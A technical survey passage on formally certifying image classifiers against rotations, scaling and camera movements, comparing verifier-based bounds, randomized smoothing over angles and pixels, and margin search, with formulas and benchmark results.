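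This is to be expected, because adding lines can only bring the bounds closer to the convex hull, whereas splitting the range makes the hull itself smaller. Where the pixel's curve is smooth, narrowing the range from 6° to 1° reduces the curve's distance from a straight line to about 1/36 of its original value.

Batten and colleagues argue against splitting because every part needs its own verifier call, which they consider "hugely time consuming" with a precise verifier. At the average of 1,044 seconds per call in their rotation test, 60 calls would take more than 17 hours for one image. That estimate is probably too high, since VENUS seems to finish much sooner on narrow ranges. In their test with ten parts, VENUS took 28.3 seconds per image in total, though on a different network.

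For a single parameter, the evidence favours splitting its range and using a fast verifier. With several parameters, the total number of parts is the product of the numbers for each parameter, so the case for avoiding splits is stronger.

Cohen and colleagues could not use the verifier that the piecewise program depends on, so their comparison relies on the program's published results. Neither paper combines piecewise bounds with many narrow ranges and a fast verifier, although doing so might reduce the number of ranges needed.

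### When the camera moves

Tilting a camera to one side rotates the picture, but turning it left or right changes the perspective. In May 2026, Durand and colleagues extended the piecewise method to such movements using *homographies*, the transformations that relate two views of a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway. A homography keeps straight lines straight but can make parallel lines converge. To find the source point, a program has to divide by a number that depends on the camera's movement and can become zero.

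Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle $\psi$ and has a focal length of $f$ pixels. For a target pixel at a horizontal distance $u$ from the centre, the source point's horizontal position is

$$X = f\,\frac{f\sin\psi+u\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi-u\sin\psi} = f\tan(\psi+\beta), \qquad \tan\beta=\frac{u}{f},$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between the camera's axis and the line of sight through that pixel. As $\psi+\beta$ approaches 90°, the denominator approaches zero and the source point runs off to infinity. Its speed, $f/\cos^2(\psi+\beta)$, then has no upper limit, and the usual calculation of a Lipschitz constant fails.

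Small turns do not come near this point. Durand and colleagues found that the critical turn was between 72° and 90° for the pixels in their tests, while their widest range of turns ended at 20°. The sum $\psi+\beta$ therefore stayed below about 38°, and the source points moved at most 1.6 times as fast as at the centre of the original view. The critical turn would be smaller for a wide-angle camera. If the outermost pixels were 60° off the axis, it would be 30°.

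Durand and colleagues built their program by rewriting the code of Batten and colleagues. For rotations of 5°, this cut the time for a CIFAR-10 image from 910 to 99 seconds. They also corrected the slope calculation, which had a half-pixel error and left out some parameter values at which the slope might be steepest. Such omissions can make a slope limit too low, and a bound based on that limit may be unsound. Super-DeepG reuses the slope calculation from the original code, so it may have the same fault. Neither paper reports a false certificate, and the effect on the published results is unknown.

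The table shows the percentage of 100 images certified for each movement. The networks are benchmarks from an annual competition for verifiers. Rotations range from 0° to 5° and movements from 0 to 1 metre.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting to one side (roll) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Tilting up or down (pitch) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Turning sideways (yaw) | 25 | 7 | 0 |
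| Moving forwards | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Moving sideways | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Moving vertically | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The highest shares are for roll and sideways movement, which in this model amount to a rotation and a shear. Durand and colleagues point out that training often includes such transformations. The team had to choose a focal length for each dataset, so the angles and distances are not those of real cameras.

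The zeros for traffic signs do not mean that every sign fails under every movement. The verifier ran out of time in 178 of the 600 cases, and in others it may have found a misclassified image that is within the bounds but that no camera movement could produce. Still, the networks are probably fragile, since earlier tests found them weak against small changes to individual pixels. Filling the border with mirrored pixels instead of black did not change the result.

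The certified share also falls quickly as the range grows. For MNIST digits with the camera turning sideways, it was 76% at 1°, 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. Durand and colleagues mention splitting as the usual remedy but report no results with it, so part of this decline may come from the bounds. For their runway classifier, they certified 1% of images for rotations of 1° and 16% for camera movements of 10 centimetres.

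### Controllers that use images

In all these tests, a single transformation applies to the whole picture. In a picture of a robot arm, the arm's parts move in different ways while the background stays still. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, used DeepG for such scenes. Their networks take an image of a simulated machine, such as a cart balancing a pole, and output the force to apply, so the proof concerns the states the machine can reach rather than a label.

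Their program cuts the scene into objects, each with a mask that marks the pixels it covers. DeepG computes linear bounds for each object's pixels and for its mask as the object moves. For one object in front of a background, the final pixel is

$$(1-\alpha)\,Y_{\text{background}} + \alpha\,Y_{\text{object}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the value of the mask. Multiplying two linear bounds does not give a linear bound, so a modified version of CROWN, a verifier similar to DeepPoly, encloses the product between new linear functions. It then carries the bounds through the controller to obtain a range of possible forces, and a model of the machine turns these into a range of possible next states. Repeating the process covers further time steps, with wider ranges each time.

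Bounding a 100×100-pixel colour image took 4.3 seconds for a pendulum and 26.2 seconds for an arm with two joints. The method needs an exact model of the machine and a scene that separates cleanly into objects. Estornell and colleagues therefore consider it suited to simulations and say that real scenes would require further guarantees.

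## Smoothing over random rotations, and why two rotations do not equal one

Randomized smoothing avoids the verifier, which is the slowest part of DeepG on large networks, by changing the classifier. It only has to run the network on many individual images, so the network's size and design hardly matter.

### A majority vote and its radius

The original version of the method puts the noise on the pixels. Take any classifier $f$, add a random number to every pixel of an image $x$, and note the label that $f$ returns. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label with the highest probability under this noise:

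$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta)=c\big),$$

where every entry of $\delta$ follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that $g$ gives the same label to every image closer to $x$ than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 because 90% of such numbers are below 1.28. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

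With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\cdot(1.28+1.28)=0.64$. That allows one pixel to change by 0.64, or a hundred pixels by 0.064 each.

The formula describes the worst classifier compatible with these probabilities. The winning label's share of the votes falls fastest if $f$ returns that label everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and the image moves straight towards the boundary. A move of length $d$ then reduces this share from $\Phi(z)$ to $\Phi(z-d/\sigma)$. In the example, $z$ is 1.28 and a move of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, so the share drops from 90% to 50%.

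Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a large network, so the program draws a finite number of noisy images, counts the labels, and uses statistical bounds. These bounds have a small chance of being wrong, so the certificate holds only with high confidence. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), which concerns deterministic certificates, smoothing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but even that is too high for security-critical uses. Lowering the rate takes more noisy images, and certifying one image already takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network.

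The certificate also applies only to $g$. The original network $f$ may still fail at an angle within the certified range, so a user who wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote, which adds computation to every prediction.

### Noise on the angle

As *Position* (2025) notes, a guarantee of this kind covers additive perturbations, which are changes added to the input. A rotation changes the pixels in a much more complicated way, but the angles of successive rotations add. Fischer and colleagues therefore added the noise to the angle instead of the pixels. Their smoothed classifier rotates the image by many random angles $\beta$ and takes the majority label.

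Let $R_\beta$ be the program that rotates an image by $\beta$, and suppose someone has already rotated the image $x$ by $\gamma$. The classifier now votes over $R_\beta(R_\gamma(x))$ for random $\beta$. If rotating by $\gamma$ and then by $\beta$ equalled a single rotation by $\beta+\gamma$, the classifier would be voting over rotations of the original image by random angles centred on $\gamma$ instead of zero. The radius formula would then apply directly to the angle. With $\sigma=30°$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, it would certify every rotation of up to 38°.

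Such a certificate would need no relaxation, verifier or Lipschitz constant. It would not need a grid to handle several parameters either, because the program would draw them all at random together. The number of votes limits the radius, though. Fischer and colleagues used 200 random angles for each MNIST digit. Even if all 200 votes agree, the statistical lower limit for $p_A$ is only about 97%, which gives a radius of 57.2° for $\sigma=30°$. At least half of their radii equalled this maximum.

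Scaling factors multiply, so enlarging by 1.2 and then by 1.1 enlarges by 1.32. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so smoothing adds the noise to the logarithm of the factor. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021), by Muravev and Petiushko, applies this method to other multiplicative parameters, such as contrast. The paper also reports that the vote hardly improves robustness in practice beyond what training on transformed images already achieved. The vote adds the certificate but makes predictions slower.

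### Exact composition, and a 3×3 image rotated twice

A transformation $\psi$ *composes exactly* if

$$\psi_\beta(\psi_\gamma(x))=\psi_{\beta+\gamma}(x)$$

for every image and all parameters. Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel by a bell-shaped average of its surroundings, has this property if the parameter is the squared radius of the blur, as *TSS* proves. A blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. (A program that evaluates the bell curve only at whole pixels satisfies this only approximately.)

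Rotations of the plane compose exactly too. Rotations of a digital image do not, because the program interpolates each time. Take a 3×3 image with one white pixel, in the middle of the right-hand column, and turn it anticlockwise by 45° twice, with black outside the image:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0.21&0.59\\0&0&0.21\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.12&0.38&0.12\\0.04&0&0.04\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

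A single turn of 90° puts every source point exactly on a pixel. The white pixel then arrives at the middle of the top row with its full brightness of 1, and everything else stays black. After two turns of 45° that pixel has a brightness of only 0.38. The first turn spread the white over three pixels, and the second averaged those averages again. The *composition error* is the difference

$$\epsilon(\beta,\gamma,x)=R_\beta(R_\gamma(x))-R_{\beta+\gamma}(x),$$

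and in this example its length, measured like the distance above, is 0.65.

Fischer and colleagues tested the vote as a practical defence, ignoring the error. Under the attack with 100 random angles, smoothing raised accuracy from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet. One prediction took about a second on CIFAR-10 and five seconds on ImageNet.

The radius is not a valid certificate. The researchers computed it for 30 images from each dataset, then rotated those images at random within the supposedly safe range. They found wrong labels for 14 of the CIFAR-10 images and one of the ImageNet images, but none for MNIST or traffic signs. In a second test, they retrained the networks with a circular mask over the images and found violations for 10 CIFAR-10 images. All of these violations disappeared when they replaced the two successive rotations with one rotation through the combined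 angle, so the composition error was the cause.

### A second layer of noise

To repair this, the program first finds an upper bound $E$ on the length of the composition error. It then makes the classifier inside the vote robust to any pixel change of length at most $E$. Such a classifier gives $R_\beta(R_\gamma(x))$ and $R_{\beta+\gamma}(x)$ the same label, although the images differ slightly. For this classifier, rotations behave as if they composed exactly, so the radius formula holds for the angle.

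Fischer and colleagues also use smoothing to build the robust inner classifier, but with noise on the pixels. For each random angle, the program runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of the rotated image and takes the majority class, which counts as one vote in the outer vote over angles. One MNIST digit takes 200 angles with 10,000 noisy copies each, or two million runs of the network. An ImageNet picture takes 50 angles with 2,500 copies each, or 125,000 runs.

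Finding a tight $E$ that holds for every pair of angles would be too expensive. The program therefore draws the angle $\beta$ at random and covers only the angle $\gamma$, which an attacker may choose, completely, using interval arithmetic on small parts of its range. If the error exceeds $E$ for a share of at most $\rho$ of the random angles, those votes might all be wrong, so the program subtracts $\rho$ from $p_A$ and adds it to $p_B$:

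$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A-\rho)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B+\rho)\Big).$$

With $\rho=0.001$, the value in the main tests, this costs very little.

A larger $E$ requires more of the noisy copies to get the same label. For MNIST, $E$ was 0.45 and the pixel noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, so the inner radius reaches $E$ only if about 96% of the copies get the same label. For ImageNet, with $E=1.35$ and noise of 0.55, more than 99% must. More noise would lower these percentages but hide more of the picture.

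Two preparatory steps keep $E$ small. A circular mask removes the corners, where rotation loses information, and a slight blur removes fine detail, where most of the interpolation error lies. Neither affects the guarantee as long as the program always applies both. Sharper interpolation increases the error. Bicubic interpolation, which uses sixteen pixels instead of four, doubles the $E$ needed to cover 99% of CIFAR-10 images from 0.55 to 1.10, which Fischer and colleagues regard as more than the inner classifier can handle.

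### When only the rotated image is available

With pixel noise, one can certify either the original image $x$ or the received image $x'$. If the two differ by less than $r$, the ball of radius $r$ around $x'$ contains $x$, so a certificate for that ball proves that both have the same label. This reasoning fails for rotation, because turning $x'$ back by the right angle does not restore $x$. A certificate for all further rotations of $x'$ therefore need not cover $x$.

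Two guarantees follow from this. For a test image whose original is known, a program can compute the composition error directly and certify every rotation of it. The share of certified test images indicates how the classifier will do on new images of the same sort, but does not guarantee the result for any one of them. Fischer and colleagues point out that DeepG and *TSS* also give guarantees of this sort. The stronger guarantee applies to a single image that has already been rotated by an unknown angle from an unknown original. It guarantees that the classifier would have given the original the same label.

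That proof needs an $E$ that holds for the unseen original. One option is to choose $E$ from the training images and check how many images it covers. If it covers at least 99% of them, the guarantee for a new image holds with that probability, in addition to the usual statistical confidence. The other is to bound the error over every original that could have produced the received image.

Fischer and colleagues compute that set of originals, the inverse, one pixel at a time. Suppose a pixel of the rotated image has the value $p'$, and one of the four original pixels behind it, $p$, has the weight $w$. The other three share the weight $1-w$ and have unknown values between 0 and 1, so

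$$\frac{p'-(1-w)}{w}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac{p'}{w}.$$

The angle is known only to within a range, so the weight is too. The program uses the smallest possible weight, which gives the widest limits. In the researchers' example, the angle lies between 23° and 26°, the rotated pixel has a value of about 0.9, and the smallest weight is about 0.37. The original pixel must then have been at least 0.73. The calculated upper limit is above 1, the maximum pixel value, so it adds no information.

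The same original pixel usually contributes to several rotated pixels, and the program keeps only the values that satisfy all of their limits. It then repeats the calculation with these narrower intervals in place of the full range from 0 to 1. Fischer and colleagues do this ten times. If no value is left for some pixel, no original could have produced the image at those angles, and the program can drop them. For the remaining angles, it compares $R_\beta(x')$ with all rotations of all possible originals and takes the largest difference as $E$.

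This works for MNIST, whose images have large uniform areas, but not for photographs. On ImageNet, the intervals for some pixels stay so wide that $E$ is around 40, while the method works only up to about 2. A person can still recognise the picture in the computed limits, so Fischer and colleagues see room for a better algorithm.

### What the certificates achieve

The published conference version has different results because of a bug in the program. Fischer and colleagues have since corrected the figures, and they thank two of the *TSS* researchers for pointing out the bug. The table uses the corrected version, with $E$ chosen from the training images. "Coverage" is the share of images for which $E$ holds, and "plain accuracy" is the accuracy of the underlying network without voting. The restricted version of ImageNet has ten broad classes.

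| Dataset | $E$ | Coverage | Plain accuracy | Certified at 10° | Certified at 30° | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 99% | 98% | 88% | 85% | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 99% | 56% | 30% | 25% | 351 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 78% | 62% | 50% | 100 |
| ImageNet | 0.95 | 75% | 38% | 24% | 12% | 100 |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 38% | 19% | 9% | 101 |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 38% | 12% | 6% | 100 |

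In the three ImageNet rows, a small $E$ certifies twice as many images at 30° as a large one, but for up to a quarter of all images the error may exceed the small $E$, and their certificates are then worthless. Much of the accuracy is lost before certification. An ordinary ImageNet network of the same design classifies 76% of images correctly, while the one trained to withstand the pixel noise classifies 38% correctly. On the restricted version of ImageNet, whose images are just as large, half of the images still pass at 30°. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the robustness of the inner network limits the method, rather than the size of the image.

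The ImageNet results also carry a weaker guarantee than the others. Interval arithmetic over the attacker's whole range of angles took too much computation for so many large images, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error at ten random angles instead. An untested angle can produce a larger error, so these certificates formally hold only against an attacker who also picks angles at random. The researchers found similar values when they did compute the full bound, so the figures may be close to what a sound calculation would give.

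Knowing the original image helps, because $E$ then has to cover only that image. On MNIST, the average $E$ falls from 0.45 to 0.34, and the certified share at 30° rises from 85% to 90%. For shifts of about 1.4 pixels, the share rises much more, from 49% to 85%. On ImageNet, the certified share for rotations reaches 16% with 200 random angles, but the votes then take about 400 seconds per image. Estimating the error, again by sampling, takes another 74 seconds on a server with 128 threads.

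To test certification of images that arrive already rotated, the researchers attacked MNIST digits and gave the certifier only the attacked images. With $E$ taken from the training images and rotations of up to 30°, it proved for 91 of 100 digits that the label was correct and the same as for the original. With $E$ computed from the inverse and rotations of up to 10°, it certified 81% of the attacked digits, and the smoothed classifier labelled only 82% correctly. Bounding the error took 0.26 seconds and the votes took 25 seconds. For shifts of up to one pixel, it certified 59%, and bounding the error took 14 seconds because the program could rule out fewer of the possible shifts.

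### Later smoothing over parameters

Three later methods also put noise on the parameters, but they treat interpolation differently.

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *DeformRS*, avoid the second interpolation altogether. Their classifier starts from the original image, adds the random angle to the attacker's angle, and resamples once:

$$\tilde g_\phi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[f(R_{\phi+\beta}(x))\big].$$

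The certificate shows that the label stays the same when $\phi$ changes. No composition error can occur, so the method needs no inner layer of noise, and the proof works for any interpolation rule. Certified accuracy is therefore high. For rotations of up to 10°, it is 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on ImageNet. For scaling, it is 90.3% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 20%, and 42.8% on ImageNet for changes of up to 15%. Each certificate uses about 100,000 votes.

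Certifying several parameters at once does not sharply increase the number of votes needed. For a rotation of up to 10° combined with scaling by up to 20% and a shift of about five pixels, the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still 50.4%. Because the certified radius is a single number, the true range of these parameters has to fit inside a ball, so some of the certificate is wasted on values outside that range.

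However, this classifier needs the original image as well as the angle. That suits a simulator in which the attacker can set only the camera's pose, but not a system that receives a rotated picture, because the vote would have to resample the picture a second time, which the certificate doesn't cover. DeepG also assumes a single interpolation, but its network classifies the rotated picture without resampling it again. Alfarra and colleagues say that their results are not directly comparable with those of DeepG, *TSS* and Fischer and colleagues. Fischer and colleagues certified 37% of known CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°. The gap between 37% and 91.8% gives a rough idea of how much the composition error reduces the share of images certified, though the networks and their training also differ.

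Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, accept that rotation and scaling do not compose. They train a second neural network to imitate the transformation, in the form $H(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x))$. The parameter and the image pass through separate encoders, whose outputs the network adds together. In that inner space the transformation is nearly an addition, and extra noise covers the part that is not. The radius becomes

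$$R=\frac{1}{2M}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),\qquad M=\max_{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{\|J_\xi\|^2}{\sigma_2^2}},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the noise on the parameter, $\sigma_2$ the extra noise, and $J_\xi$ measures how far the imitation departs from pure addition after a transformation by $\xi$. If $J_\xi$ is zero, the formula is the ordinary one.

This certificate covers an image that someone has already transformed once before the classifier transforms it again. But $M$ depends on the original image, so the certificate applies only to test images whose originals are known. It also assumes that the imitation is accurate to within some $\varepsilon$, in which case the true radius is at least $R(1-A\varepsilon)$ for a constant $A$. For the certificate to be sound, this error bound would have to hold for all the images and parameters involved, and proving that about a neural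 network is itself a verification problem.

Hao and colleagues' method mainly helps with effects such as zoom blur, which have no convenient formula. For rotation and scaling, it certified somewhat fewer images than *TSS*, which puts noise on the pixels at a grid of angles. On CIFAR-10, it certified 65.6% of images for rotations of up to 10°, compared with 70.6% for *TSS*, and 54.3% for scaling by up to 30%, compared with 58.8%. An attack designed for Hao and colleagues' smoothed classifier left it with 68.4% accuracy on the rotations, so the certificate was nearly as good as it could be. An ordinary network kept 65.4% under the same attack, so smoothing provided a proof but little extra robustness here.

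Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *General Lipschitz*, assume that two transformations in a row always equal a single one with some combined parameter, which need not be the sum. Brightness and contrast changes satisfy this assumption, as do whole-pixel shifts. Their method estimates numerically how fast the vote can change with the parameters, and it works well for combinations of transformations. It certified 46% of ImageNet images against brightness changes of up to 0.2 combined with shifts of up to 56 pixels, compared with 2% for *TSS*. Rotation and scaling with interpolation violate the assumption, so the method gives no certificate for them, whether or not the image has already been resampled. Korzh and colleagues name this as the main limitation and leave such transformations to future work.

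No new method that smooths over the angle itself seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, covers only a single interpolation of a known image. The stronger guarantee, for an image that arrives already rotated, therefore still depends on the 2020 method. When $E$ must hold for every possible original, that method works only on images as simple as handwritten digits.

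## Testing finitely many angles and covering the gaps

A program can also run the classifier on the image at finitely many angles, then prove that its answer cannot change between them. This proof needs a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change as the image turns. *TSS* gets this limit by adding noise to the pixels. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) leaves the classifier unchanged and estimates the limit from its outputs.

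### A safe radius at every tested angle

For rotation and scaling, *TSS* uses the original form of smoothing, which adds noise to the pixels but not to the angle. The radius formula from the previous section therefore applies directly to distances between images. The classifier never resamples the picture, so there is no composition error.

To certify a test image $x$ for the angles from $a$ to $b$, the program rotates it by $N$ evenly spaced angles $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ and takes a vote on each result. Every vote gives a radius, and the smallest one is

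$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\,\min_{i}\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(p_A^{(i)}\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(p_B^{(i)}\big)\Big),$$

where $p_A^{(i)}$ and $p_B^{(i)}$ are the bounds on the vote shares at the angle $\theta_i$. The program then needs the largest gap,

$$M=\max_{a\le\theta\le b}\;\min_{i}\;\big\|g_x(\theta)-g_x(\theta_i)\big\|,$$

which is the distance from the worst-placed rotated image to the nearest tested one. If the correct label wins at all $N$ angles and $M<R$, every rotated image lies inside the safe ball around some tested image, so the classifier labels it correctly.

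The balls lie along the curve of rotated images, so unlike a convex set over the same range, they need not contain the average of the two most extreme rotations. But they include some pixel noise around every rotated image, so the network has to tolerate noise as well as rotation.

Like DeepG, the method has to start from the original image, so it cannot certify a picture that arrives already rotated.

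### Measuring the gaps without the network

Since $M$ involves infinitely many angles, the program computes an upper bound for it using two grids. The coarse grid consists of the $N$ tested angles, and the network runs only on these. The fine grid has $n$ angles between each pair of neighbouring tested angles. At each fine angle, the program computes the rotated image and compares it with the images at the two neighbouring tested angles.

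Write $d_i(\theta)$ for the squared distance between the image at $\theta$ and the tested image at $\theta_i$, and $h$ for the step of the fine grid. Between $\theta_i$ and $\theta_{i+1}$ the squared gap is at most

$$\max_{\gamma}\;\min_{k\in\{i,\,i+1\}}\;\frac{d_k(\gamma)+d_k(\gamma+h)}{2}\;+\;L\,h,$$

where $\gamma$ runs over the fine angles. The last term allows for whatever happens between two of them. For rotation, the constant is

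$$L=\max_i\sum_{p}2\,r_p\,c_p\,b_p .$$

The sum covers every pixel and colour channel. The distance of the pixel from the centre is $r_p$. As the angle goes from $\theta_i$ to $\theta_{i+1}$, the pixel's source point moves through one or more cells, where $c_p$ is the highest contrast within any one cell and $b_p$ is the value of the brightest original pixel. Black or uniform areas add nothing to the sum.

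The proof of this constant omits a factor of two, because the slope of a squared difference is twice the difference times the pixel's speed. The bound still holds because its last term uses the full step $h$, when half a step would be enough. For scaling, the factor 2 becomes $\sqrt2/a^2$, where $a$ is the smallest scaling factor, which gives 2.9 for images that shrink to 70%. The main text's formula is also valid for scaling, but the appendix on scaling gives only half the allowance, so a program that followed it could underestimate the gap.

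The constant exists only if no pixel value jumps, so the method needs the circular mask for rotation and the separate treatment of jumps for scaling, both described earlier. Covering scaling with a border that is not black would require blackening every pixel that can fall outside the original image, which is about half the picture at a factor of 0.7.

A test on CIFAR-10 illustrates how much the fine grid matters. It covers rotations of up to 10° together with brightness changes of up to 10%. The classifier then also varies the brightness at random, with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and for brightness changes of up to $b_0$ the condition becomes

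$$R>\sqrt{M^2+(\sigma/\sigma_b)^2\,b_0^2}.$$

The tested angles are 0.036° apart when $N=556$. With 200 fine angles in each gap, the average bound on $M$ was 0.131, and the method certified 42.0% of images. With 2,000 fine angles and the same noise level, the average bound fell to about 0.05, and the method certified 70.2%. If the pixel noise is 0.05, the correct label must win about 99.6% of the votes at every angle under the looser bound, but only about 87% under the tighter one.

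With the finer grid, the image comparisons took 22.5 seconds instead of 2. They do not depend on the network, so a user can store the result and reuse it for another network.

### Five million runs, and how to avoid most of them

With 556 angles and 10,000 noisy copies each, one certificate could take 5.56 million runs of the network. To reduce this number, the program draws the copies in batches and moves on to the next angle as soon as the radius exceeds the required value. If an angle still fails after all its copies, the program skips the remaining angles and does not certify the image.

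An easy image needs far fewer runs. If all 256 copies in a first batch get the correct label, the lower bound on that label's share is about 95%. At a noise level of 0.05, this gives a radius of 0.082, which already exceeds a gap of 0.05. An image that passes this way at every angle takes about 142,000 runs.

The shortcut slightly weakens the statistical guarantee. The pseudo-code divides the permitted error of 0.1% among the angles, but it checks the bound after every batch and stops at the first success, so each extra check adds a chance of accepting a false result. With up to 40 checks per angle on CIFAR-10, the error could reach 4% in the worst case. The actual error should be far lower, because successive checks share most of their data.

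On one Tesla T4 graphics card, certifying rotations took 20 seconds per image for MNIST, 53 seconds for CIFAR-10 at up to 10°, and 39 minutes for ImageNet. Scaling took about half as long on ImageNet. Adding a second interpolated parameter would take far more computation, since a grid of 556 angles and 556 scaling factors has 309,136 points and would need up to three billion runs of the network. *TSS* combines rotation or scaling with brightness changes and a little pixel noise, but it does not combine rotation with scaling.

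### Results for rotation and scaling

The table shows the percentage of 500 test images from each dataset that each method certified. The second column is the method just described, and "smoothing over angles" is the method of Fischer and colleagues. A "≤" marks an upper limit on a baseline's result, and brackets mark baseline results from an easier test.

| Test | Pixel noise at tested values | DeepG | Intervals | Semantify-NN | Smoothing over angles |
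|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 97.4 | ≤ 85.8 (±30°) | ≤ 6.0 (±30°) | ≤ 92.5 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 70.6 | 62.5 | 20.2 | – | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 63.6 | 10.6 | 0.0 | ≤ 49.4 | 22 |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 30.4 | – | – | – | 16 (random attack) |
| MNIST, scaling ±30% | 97.2 | 85.0 | 16.4 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±30% | 58.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| ImageNet, scaling ±30% | 26.4 | – | – | – | – |

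Semantify-NN's published results give only the average certified angle, so its limits have to be inferred from that average. For MNIST the average is 46.24°, which means that at most 92.48% of images can have reached 50°. A larger share would have raised the average, because 92.48% of 50° is already 46.24°.

The comparison with DeepG reflects differences in the networks as well as in the proof methods. The *TSS* team ran DeepG on the networks released with DeepG's code, which had probably not been trained on 30° rotations, so the 10.6% may be due as much to wrong labels as to loose bounds. At 10°, *TSS* certified 85% of the images that its network classified correctly without rotation, compared with the 87.8% that Balunović and colleagues had reported for DeepG. The lead at 10° therefore comes mainly from its more accurate 110-layer network. *TSS* can use such a network more easily because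 it needs only the network's labels. Super-DeepG has since certified 65% of images in this test, and it runs much faster.

ImageNet is where the method went furthest beyond its rivals. Its 30.4% holds against any angle, unlike the 16% for smoothing over angles. Distance is the main obstacle on such large images, because it adds up the changes in about 150,000 numbers. The gaps are wider, so the classifier needs more noise, and noise lowers accuracy:

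| Noise level on ImageNet, rotation ±30° | Accuracy without rotation | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.0 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

An ordinary network has an accuracy of 74.4% on the same images. Under the strongest attacks in the paper, its accuracy was 37.0% for rotation and 49.8% for scaling. The smoothed classifiers' accuracies were 37.8% and 36.4%. For scaling on ImageNet, a user who wants the proof therefore has to accept lower accuracy under known attacks. By contrast, for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 30°, smoothing and robust training raised accuracy under attack from 21.4% to 69.4%.

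The certificates also cover rotations larger than those used in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained for rotations of up to about 30° still had a certified accuracy of 48.2% at 50° and 37.4% at 60°.

### Searching the network's margin

Wang and colleagues use neither noise nor distances between images. Their program, GeoRobust, looks at a single number, the *margin* by which the correct class $c$ beats its closest rival:

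$$m(\theta)=f_c\big(g_x(\theta)\big)-\max_{i\ne c}f_i\big(g_x(\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ can stand for several parameters, such as an angle, a scaling factor and two shifts. If the lowest margin over the whole range is positive, the network is robust for that image. Finding the lowest margin is a search in one to four dimensions, regardless of the number of pixels and layers.

The search builds on DIRECT, an algorithm that Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman published in 1993. It goes through these steps:

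1. The program rescales every parameter range to length one, which turns the search space into a cube, and computes the margin at the centre.
2. It cuts the cube into thirds along its sides and computes the margin at the centre of each new box.
3. It selects the boxes that might contain the lowest margin and cuts those into thirds.
4. It repeats the third step until it runs out of time or the boxes reach a minimum size.

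Selecting boxes does not require a known Lipschitz constant. For any assumed constant $K$, the lowest margin a box could contain is the value at its centre minus $K$ times its size. As $K$ increases, this bound depends more on the box's size and less on the value at its centre, so large, unexplored boxes become more likely to have the lowest bound. DIRECT selects every box that has the lowest bound for at least one $K$. GeoRobust selects a few more boxes of each size, because a graphics card can evaluate them all in one pass.

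At least one of the largest remaining boxes gets cut in every round, so the boxes shrink everywhere and the search eventually finds the lowest margin of any continuous function. Wang and colleagues also prove a rate. With $n$ parameters and $T$ rounds, the lowest margin found exceeds the true minimum by less than

$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n},$$

if $K$ is a valid Lipschitz constant for the margin on the rescaled cube. The number of rounds still grows exponentially with $n$, as for other black-box searches. For four parameters and 150 rounds, the limit in the ImageNet tests, the error bound is $0.29\,K$, which is too loose to certify much.

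### What an estimated slope can prove

DIRECT can find the minimum without a value for $K$, but it does not show when it has found it. A certificate needs a lower bound on the margin, which GeoRobust estimates from the samples. It multiplies the steepest slope between any two neighbouring samples by half the summed side lengths of the box around the lowest margin found, then subtracts the product from that margin. If the result is positive, GeoRobust counts the image as verified.

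The slope between two samples is never steeper than the true maximum and is usually flatter, so the estimated slope tends to be too low, which can make the lower bound on the margin too high. For example, if the margin is 1 at every sample, the estimated slope is zero and the program reports a lower bound of 1, even if the margin drops below zero between samples.

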